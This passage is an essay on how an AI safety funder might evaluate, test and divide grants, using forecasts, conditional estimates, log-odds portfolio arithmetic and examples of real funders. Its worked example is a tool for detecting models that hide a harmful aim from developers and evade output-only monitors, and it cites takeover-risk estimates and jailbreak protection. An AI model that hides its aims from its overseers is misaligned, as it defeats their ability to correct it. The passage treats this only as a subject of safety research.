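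Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites. The top question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.14% for a popular question about when machines would match human intelligence. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast extinction alongside four of the most informative questions.

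Eight people is a very small sample, and nobody will know until 2030 whether they change their minds as they said they would. But the superforecasters cared most about concrete harm, while the experts also cared about whether alignment was working. Good alignment results, such as a successful interpretability tool, might therefore persuade only people who were already worried rather than win over the sceptics.

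The method also lets the funder check her own estimates for mistakes. The estimates a person would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to their current estimate. In one of the Institute's illustrations, someone at 25% thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. The weighted average is 25%. If the funder would become more confident in a project after a good test result but no less confident after a bad one, she has made a mistake.

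### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. In the Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of over a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress was slow, and 5% if it was rapid (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

Forecasters can do the same for a safeguard, which is nearly what the funder wants. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. The experts also considered scenarios in which AI let 10% or 50% of non-experts make live influenza virus. The Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the experts thought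 the risk would fall back close to the baseline if both the best models were kept proprietary and protected against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA were made to screen their customers and orders.

These forecasters had no grant at stake, so they are better judges than the team that wants the money. But they expected the dangerous abilities no earlier than 2030, and *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* notes that AI already had some of these abilities.

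A conditional forecast can also mislead when the condition tends to occur alongside other things that affect the outcome. In Alexander's example, if one party tends to win elections when the economy is already bad, its victories will predict a bad economy even if its policies do no harm.

The funder could easily make this mistake. Suppose half of developers are careful, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, and half are careless, with a 15% risk. The training method has no effect on risk, but 80% of careful developers adopt it and only 20% of careless ones do. A perfect forecaster would put the risk at 7% for developers who adopt the method and 13% for those who don't, so the method would seem to lower risk by six percentage points. She could avoid the mistake by asking for separate forecasts for careful and careless developers, which would show no difference between those who adopt the method and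 those who don't.

AI forecasters could make it practical to ask about many such combinations. On ordinary questions they are now about as good as professionals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that the best professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin that could easily be luck. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts from four leading models, with some forecasts conditional on how capable AI becomes. The models' forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 6%, three times the human experts' figure.

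That isn't a reason to believe the models over the experts, since neither has a track record of forecasting catastrophes. Alexander reports that about a year ago AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The Institute is testing them on cause and effect with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Researchers can't rerun real events this way, but they will at least learn how much harder causal questions are than ordinary ones.

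### Testing the steps before the catastrophe

The lack of a control group matters only for the catastrophe. Many earlier steps in a project's causal chain can be publicly shown to fail. If a model with the new training behaves no better than a copy without it, or the effect doesn't last, or developers don't adopt the method, the team can't claim to have lowered the risk that way.

Funders can test some comparisons between projects even when they can't test how much each project lowers risk in absolute terms. Suppose two teams build tools for detecting hidden aims, and one tool catches twice as many as the other. If developers would use both tools in the same way, and the hidden aims they catch are equally dangerous, the better tool removes twice as much risk. A funder can conclude this without knowing whether the baseline risk is 1% or 50%.

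She also needs to imagine only the world without this particular grant, not AI development without any safety work. This baseline is hard to estimate but has a clear meaning.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They think forecasts of AI milestones are worthwhile, and they object to forecasts of extinction only as a basis for public policy, where governments have to justify restrictions to people who disagree. They say private decision makers may find extinction forecasts helpful, and the funder is a private decision maker. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, thinks such probabilities can be useful for policy too. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers asked how they could be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk when the risk is so uncertain. That is a good question, and they answer it only by promising a later essay.

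Only the last step of the critique holds up. No experiment shows that catching a hidden aim in a test model averts a catastrophe, because nobody has seen the catastrophe or knows that a hidden aim would cause it. Smaller disasters might provide some evidence. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. After such an event, investigators could see which safeguards had worked, though perhaps not against the causes that matter most.

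So when the funder compares an interpretability tool with a theory of generalisation, which would prevent catastrophes in different ways, her ranking depends partly on argument, but she can still find out how little evidence she has. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses the example of a six-sided die with three sides hidden. One visible side has a star and the other two are blank, so there is firm evidence for only one star in six, but there could be as many as four. Lohn suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. An expert who puts the chance at 25% might have solid evidence both ways, or might have evidence worth 0.1% for and 0.3% against and be ignorant about the other 99.6%. For the last step, most honest answers would look more like the second. Asking for both figures will stop a team from presenting a guess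 as a measurement, though it won't tell the funder which team to fund.

### Reviewing past grants

A funder can also look back at what earlier grants achieved. Evidence that this changes what people do is rare, but there is one example. Lightcone Infrastructure, which supports the AI safety community, shut down one of its core programmes because it seriously doubted whether the programme had done more good than harm.

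More often, people keep disagreeing about whether an intervention helped. Campos and Schiff describe a long dispute over the results of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so accelerated AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or slightly earlier, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety. A reviewer could look for signs of that influence, but can't rerun OpenAI's fundraising without the grant. Sempere's experiments showed that evaluators also disagree widely about the value of past grants.

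Reviews are more useful when the funder has written down her expectations beforehand. Suppose she makes 20 grants and gives each a 60% chance of producing its first promised result, so she expects 12 successes. If her estimates were right and the grants independent, she would see seven or fewer successes only about 2% of the time, so a result that low would suggest she had been too optimistic.

She could also follow the teams she narrowly turned down. If they find other money and produce similar results, her grants are probably making less difference than she thought. The teams she rejected may be slightly weaker, so when she can't choose between two applications, she could toss a coin. The teams that lose the toss would give her a small control group for measuring her grants' effect on outcomes other than the catastrophe.

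### A form for the next grant

The funder can ask every team to agree to four answers before she pays. The answers should cover results that matter as well as results that are easy to check. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined matching human intelligence as doing well in graduate exams, which they thought meant little for policy. An interpretability team could similarly promise to explain a million parts of a model and do so without making anyone safer.

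Here is how she might fill in the form for a tool that detects when a model is hiding something. All the numbers are invented.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How would the work lower the risk? | A model may hide a harmful aim from its developer. The tool looks for signs of this in the model's internal activity, so that the developer can retrain the model or hold it back. |
| What result does the team expect, and by when? | By 31 December 2027, the tool flags at least 60 of 100 models that outsiders have trained to hide an aim. At least 20 of these are models that a monitor reading only their answers misses. It wrongly flags at most 5 of 100 ordinary models. |
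| What result would stop the work? | The tool flags fewer than 40 of the 100, or finds fewer than 5 that the simpler monitor misses, or wrongly flags more than 20 ordinary models. |
| Who will judge? | An outside evaluator trains the test models, keeps secret which ones have a hidden aim, and earns the same fee whatever the result. |

If the result falls between success and failure, the team gets six more months and one more test, with new models. The evaluator should use the strongest models available at the time, since the models of 2026 will probably be badly out of date.

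With 100 test models, luck won't matter much. A tool that catches 70% of hidden aims would score below 60 about 1% of the time, and one that catches half would score 60 or more about 3% of the time. The test's weak point is that models trained by outsiders to hide an aim may differ from a model that developed one by itself, and the test can't rule this out.

The funder should also write down how each result would change her estimate. Suppose she expects the $10 million project to remove 0.3 basis points of risk, and gives the tool a 30% chance of passing. She would expect 0.9 basis points if it passes and only about 0.04 if it fails, which average to about 0.3 when weighted by those odds. Funding the whole project at the start would cost about $33 million per basis point.

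Now suppose that reaching the test takes $3 million, and that she pays the other $7 million only if the tool passes, ignoring results between a pass and a fail. She expects to spend $5.1 million and to remove 0.27 basis points, so the price falls to about $19 million per basis point. She gets this lower price only if she refuses to pay the $7 million when the tool fails, even if it has many users and citations by then.

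## Dividing a budget among interventions

The funder estimates that $10 million would remove 0.33 basis points of risk if it all went to the training team, and 0.30 if it all went to the interpretability team. Dividing the money might remove more than either. Teams usually do their most valuable work first, so the last dollar a team receives achieves less than the first. This table shows how many basis points of risk each successive $2 million might remove with each team (the breakdown into $2 million steps is invented).

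| Team | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Interpretability | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Generalisation | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

She should spend $4 million on training, $4 million on interpretability and $2 million on generalisation. That removes 0.44 basis points, a third more than the training team would remove alone. The general rule is to fund each option until the next dollar would do the same amount of good in any of them. She would want this mix even if she were certain of every number and didn't mind gambling, because each option has diminishing returns.

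The rule works less well when returns don't fall steadily. If the interpretability team couldn't test anything until it had $3 million, its first $2 million might achieve nothing, and she would have to compare whole projects.

How a donor should divide a budget also depends on what other funders give. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts the AI safety giving of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, at about $1 billion for 2026. Another $10 million hardly changes the returns in a field of that size, so a small funder choosing between whole fields can put everything into the best one. Individual donors don't have to reproduce the mix that the field as a whole needs.

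*Plan 1 and Plan 2* applies this reasoning to a big split in AI safety, between stopping the race to superintelligence by international agreement (Plan 1) and making things go well despite the race (Plan 2). The author, who is moving into work on Plan 1, thinks Plan 2 gets so much more money that the next dollar does more good in Plan 1, even for someone who has more hope for Plan 2. Suppose a donor thinks Plan 2 is four times as promising, but it already has ten times the money. If the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money a plan already has, that dollar does two and a half times as much good in Plan 1 as in Plan 2.

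Dickens tentatively makes the same assumption about returns in a review of neglected AI projects. He supposes a 20% chance that an AI aligned with people would still be bad for animals. Work on that problem gets much less than 20% of the funding that AI safety gets, so he concludes that an extra dollar would do more good there. The comparison also assumes that the two problems are about equally bad and equally easy to work on, which readers may doubt. A plan can have little funding because people overlooked it or because well-informed people expect it to fail, so the funder should find out which before treating neglect as a reason to fund it.

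### Easy, middling and hard worlds

The table of $2 million steps treats each team's work as separate from the others'. That can be badly wrong when the funder doesn't know how hard alignment is.

Suppose she thinks three worlds are equally likely, with baseline risks of catastrophe of 5%, 50% and 95%. Intervention X halves the odds of catastrophe in all three. Intervention Y divides the odds by eight, but only in the hard world, where the risk is 95%, perhaps because it is a new theory that nobody needs if ordinary methods work. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each intervention removes.

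| Baseline risk | X alone | Y alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 24.6 | 40.7 |
| Average | 7.9 | 8.2 | 19.9 |

If she can fund only one, she should choose Y, but its advantage is small. X would be the better choice if she lowered the hard world's probability from a third to 30% and split the rest evenly.

If she can fund both X and Y, she lowers the risk by 19.9 points, more than the 16.1 points their separate gains add up to. The extra reduction comes from the hard world, where Y lowers the risk from 95% to 70% and X then lowers it to 54%. X gains 16 points there, but would have gained only 4.5 starting from 95%, because halving the odds lowers the risk most when the risk is near 50%.

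Economists call goods complements if each makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if each partly replaces the other. If the interventions' effects on log-odds add, she can determine exactly which kind of pair she has by multiplying the odds of catastrophe before either intervention by the odds after both. The two are complements if the product is above 1 and substitutes if it is below 1. In the hard world the product is 19 × 1.19, or about 23, so they are complements. When the effects are small, the two are complements if the risk is above half and substitutes if it is below half.

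Optimists and pessimists should divide their budgets differently. If two interventions each halve the odds, someone sure that the baseline risk is 10% will remove 7.3 percentage points by funding both, not the 9.5 they would get by adding the separate estimates. Someone sure that it is 95% will remove 12.4 points instead of 9.0, so a pessimist who evaluates each project alone will undervalue all of them.

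### If the effects don't add

These conclusions depend on the effects of X and Y adding in log-odds, and nobody has shown that the effects of real interventions do. This table holds their separate effects fixed and varies only their combined effect in the hard world.

| How X and Y combine | Risk left in the hard world | Average gain from both |
|---|---|---|
| Y already does everything X would do | 70% | 14.6 |
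| Each independently prevents a share of catastrophes | 67% | 15.7 |
| Effects on log-odds add | 54% | 19.9 |
| Each helps with a separate problem, and people must solve both | 44% | 23.5 |

In the first two rows, the two interventions are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, even though the risk is far above 50%. Two monitors that catch different accidents belong in the second row. A method for training honest models and a method for preventing their theft might belong in the last row, since a stolen model can do harm no matter how honest the original was.

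Funding X and Y together beats funding either alone in every row, so a funder who can afford both needn't work out which row applies. The row matters more if someone else has already paid for X, because Y then adds between 6.7 and 15.6 points depending on the row. Before funding Y, she should ask its team what else has to go right for the work to matter, and whether X would already deal with the same failures.

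### Greenblatt's five plans

Worlds also differ in political will, which determines how much time there is for safety work. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts them on this basis.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What that makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years of slow, controlled progress with a lot of safety work |
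| B | The US government | One to three years of lead time for safety |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months, if it spends its lead on safety |
| D | A small team inside a company | Risk reduction with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Very little, except trying to create more political will |

He estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. But after weighing how likely each situation is and how much risk it leaves, he thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D.

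Some invented probabilities show why. If Plan A has a 5% chance of happening, eliminating its 7% risk would lower the overall risk by 0.35 percentage points. If Plan D has a 40% chance, lowering its risk by one percentage point would lower the overall risk by 0.4 points. Plan E leaves the most risk, but hardly anyone in that scenario would use the research. On this view, the staff and leaders of AI companies matter a great deal because Plans C and D depend on them.

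Moving the world from one plan to another could be worth more than improving any single plan. By Greenblatt's figures, a campaign that made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan E one point less likely would lower the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points. This assumes that cooperation itself causes the difference in risk between the two plans, but some of that difference may exist because worlds where governments cooperate are safer in other ways.

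In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and China agree to slow down and check each other's data centres. Mowshowitz collected the responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Greenblatt thought the plan unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, partly because an incomplete version would still help. Marius Hobbhahn at first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, but then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem and that the plan was still the best anyone had.

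### Counting conditions

Hobbhahn's first reaction is close to the advice in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* to focus on the routes to success that depend on the fewest conditions. The post's main example is the Google DeepMind plan by Shah and colleagues. It lists eight conditions for that plan to work, such as capabilities improving without sudden jumps and Google being able to tell which capabilities are dangerous. If each condition has an independent 90% chance of being met, the chance that all eight are met is 43%.

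The author would prefer to fund several actions, so that if one fails, another may still be enough. If three actions each have an independent 50% chance of being enough, at least one succeeds 87.5% of the time. As with safeguards, this works only if the failures are uncorrelated. The author reads a report by Barnett and Scher as implying that the strategy with the fewest conditions is "Off Switch and Halt", which means building the ability to stop dangerous AI development and then stopping it.

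That seems to count against Greenblatt's C and D. But the number of conditions is a poor guide by itself, as the post acknowledges in a footnote, because a plan's chance of success depends on the probability that all its conditions hold. A plan with two conditions at 30% each has a 9% chance of working, while one with five conditions at 80% each has a 33% chance. A worldwide halt has only one condition, that governments agree, but it may be the hardest of all to meet.

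Even the joint probability doesn't determine where the next dollar should go, since the plan most likely to succeed may already have all the money it can use. The funder can get more from the advice by applying it to her own grants. If all three of her teams need developers to adopt their work voluntarily, giving some money to a group that could make adoption compulsory would protect her other grants.

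### When to pay for a study first

Her two leading teams are almost tied, at 0.33 and 0.30 basis points for $10 million. Suppose the 0.33 is the average of two equally likely outcomes. If the training method's effect survives later training, the grant is worth 0.60, and if it doesn't, 0.06. The interpretability grant is worth 0.30 either way. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume she gives all the money to one team and a grant's value is proportional to its size.

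She can pay someone $500,000 to test whether the effect survives. If the test is always right, she will fund training when the result is good and interpretability when it is bad. Spending the full $10 million this way would be worth 0.45 on average, or 0.43 after paying for the test. That is about 30% more than funding the leading option now.

Real tests make mistakes, so the table gives less accurate ones too.

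| Chance that the test is right | Risk removed, after paying for the test | Most she should pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.43 | $2.7 million |
| 75% | 0.36 | $1.4 million |
| 55% | 0.31 | Nothing |

The last test gives some information, but even after a bad result the training grant would be worth 0.303, just above interpretability's 0.30, so she would fund training whatever the test showed. The value of a study is the expected value of her best choice after seeing the result, minus the value of her best choice now, so a study that could not change her choice is worth nothing to her.

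The test costs the same whatever the size of the grant, so the 75% test is worth $500,000 only if she has at least $3.6 million to allocate. If waiting for the result would reduce the grant's value by more than about 9%, she should skip that test and fund the training team today. People who expect dangerous AI within two or three years will therefore commission fewer studies than people who expect it in twenty, and only quick ones.

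Forecasts are among the cheapest studies available. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (FutureSearch, 2026) forecasts what would happen if each of 18 AI safety proposals open for funding in July received none, part or all of the money. The difference between the forecasts estimates what a donation adds. Each forecast needed a concrete outcome. For ControlAI, a campaign group, it was a sitting member of a parliament signing its public statement. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining models, it was a lab or a government institute documenting their use in an official evaluation.

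These outcomes measure adoption, not whether the tool or the campaign makes anyone safer. FutureSearch also left out proposals that didn't suit the method, such as community spaces. A donor who relied on the forecasts alone would tend to favour proposals whose outcomes are easy to count. Still, a forecast that a grant would change nothing is a good reason to investigate further before making it.

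### How funders choose

None of the funders described here publishes a figure for risk removed per dollar. Their methods range from formal scoring to trusting one person's judgement.

Government funding has the most formal selection process. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty projects received grants from the £27 million programme. One grant went to LawZero for Scientist AI, which Dung and Mai had thought too expensive for companies in a race. The five criteria would identify good research, but none directly covers what would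 happen without the grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, comes closest to the textbook rule. Its evaluators draw a curve for every applicant showing how much good each further dollar would do. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators to show how much he wants to defer to each. As an evaluator explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), everyone then takes turns giving to the remaining option they value most. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommendations, broken down by three groups of evaluators.

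The breakdown suggests that funding depends heavily on who is judging. One group recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, another $46,000 and the third nothing. This may exaggerate the disagreement, since there is less reason to fund an organization that others have already funded. The quality of the curves also depends on how carefully evaluators consider each application. In the 2026 round, evaluators had over 200 applications and were supposed to spend about 30 hours in total, or about nine minutes per application. One evaluator spent longer, sometimes several times longer, and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down". Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the same method, lets evaluators stick to the areas they know.

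Coefficient Giving relies on its staff to choose grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). One $10 million grant took 12 days from the first conversation. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Most of Coefficient Giving's AI teams specialise by topic and hedge across different arrival dates for transformative AI, while one team plans for it to arrive within a few years. The organisation expects to keep refusing good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

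In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a staff member writes that a charity may be able to use more money well, but not "above our ROI bar on the current margin". This threshold is the marginal rule in other words. The staff member also claims that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and that without enough grantmakers the money stays unspent.

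Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He could name five organisations that might each use another $10 million, and temporary evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund find such groups in a month or two. He argued that if their method works, Coefficient Giving could copy it, and if it does harm, it should stop. The staff member replied that some groups want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, some fall below the bar, and others haven't been investigated yet because no one has had time. New staff would also spend much of their time finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet, which takes far longer than answering applications.

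If staff time really is the limit, a funder should compare grants by the risk they remove per month of work, not per dollar. Suppose a grantmaker has a month and can investigate either a $20 million grant that removes 0.4 basis points of risk or a $1 million grant that removes 0.1. The smaller grant removes five times as much risk per dollar, but the larger one removes four times as much per month of work. A large funder should choose the larger grant, and smaller funders can then look for cost-effective grants among those it has no time to investigate.

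Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a scheme built for such grants, in which Manifund gives budgets to individuals chosen for "taste, capacity, dealflow". It judges the scheme by its successes, such as a $143,000 grant that helped start the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a well-funded organisation. A few large successes can justify a programme in which most grants fail, but the merger shows that another funder liked the work, not that the work lowered risk.

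Personal judgement can lead to very different portfolios. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* describes the approach of an anonymous funder who supports only work that might still help against a superintelligence, preferably by people already doing good things without a grant. This funder considers most interpretability work harmful to fund, because it may help developers build more capable models first. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, recently recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research, whose work includes AI control, another field the anonymous funder avoids. A funder who specializes in worlds where alignment is hard can still be useful to a field that mostly prepares for easier ones. But if the anonymous funder is right about interpretability, other funders' grants for most of that work do harm.

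### Should funders publish more?

Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone publishes estimates of how much $10 million for a given charity would reduce the risk of extinction. A member of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, replied that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that Longview sends the reports on its private funds to donors instead of publishing them, so that the funds can support riskier or confidential projects.

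Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and used to work at GiveWell, gave several reasons why public estimates would be less useful in this field than in global health. Estimates soon go out of date because the field changes fast, and an election can greatly change the value of a group that works with one party. There are fewer small donors to use the estimates, and the answers depend on difficult philosophical questions. Neel Nanda thought estimates could work only with explicit assumptions, for example an estimate of what another million dollars would achieve according to one worldview.

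Austin Chen of Manifund pointed instead to incentives, since the big funders will have money whether or not they publish, and publishing exposes them to criticism. Chen added that criticising people you know in a small field takes a thick skin. *GiveWell for AI Safety* also acknowledges that strategy and staffing can make openness hard, but calls for someone to publish evaluations as GiveWell did in its early days.

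Publishing a rough model can expose errors that its author might not otherwise find. In the same discussion, Dickens linked to his model of AnimalHarmBench, a project that tests how AI models treat animals. Someone who knew the project's costs replied that they were about a tenth of what he had assumed, which would make the project ten times as cost-effective.

Zabel's reasons count against spending years on precise public estimates, but much less against releasing the rough ones that funders already use, with a date and the main assumptions. Confidential projects are a fair exception. As a smaller step, one reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund why it had left a charity short of money. The Fund could then tell whether the charity had fallen below the bar or was still in the queue. *We’re building grantmaking.ai* proposes letting people review grants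 in public and build a track record, so that donors can see whose judgement to trust.

### Personal fit

A researcher can't divide a career into five equal parts the way the funder divides $10 million, so the mix of interventions has to come from different people choosing different work.

Estimates of the value of alignment work are so uncertain that most choices between areas are close to ties. Personal fit is a good way to break these ties because it's much easier to assess. A researcher who tries interpretability and generalisation for a month each will learn which one they are better at, but will probably learn little about which is more likely to prevent a catastrophe. If they turn out to be three times as productive in interpretability, that outweighs a guess that generalisation matters one and a half times as much.

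Fit also depends on who else would do the job. Someone who is 20% better than the runner-up adds only that difference by taking a post, but adds the whole value of the work if the post would otherwise stay empty. Coefficient Giving's recruiters say posts commonly do stay empty, since they often hire fewer grantmakers than planned. Dickens reasoned similarly in his review, where he looked at policy advocacy instead of technical research partly because people with more expertise were already searching for neglected research ideas.

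A commenter on *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* wanted somebody to pay writers for stories about well-behaved AI, as a cheap addition to every other plan. The commenter had considered founding an organisation to do this, but would "much rather be doing maths" and asked anyone better suited to get in touch. If nobody did within a few months, the commenter expected to have to try anyway.
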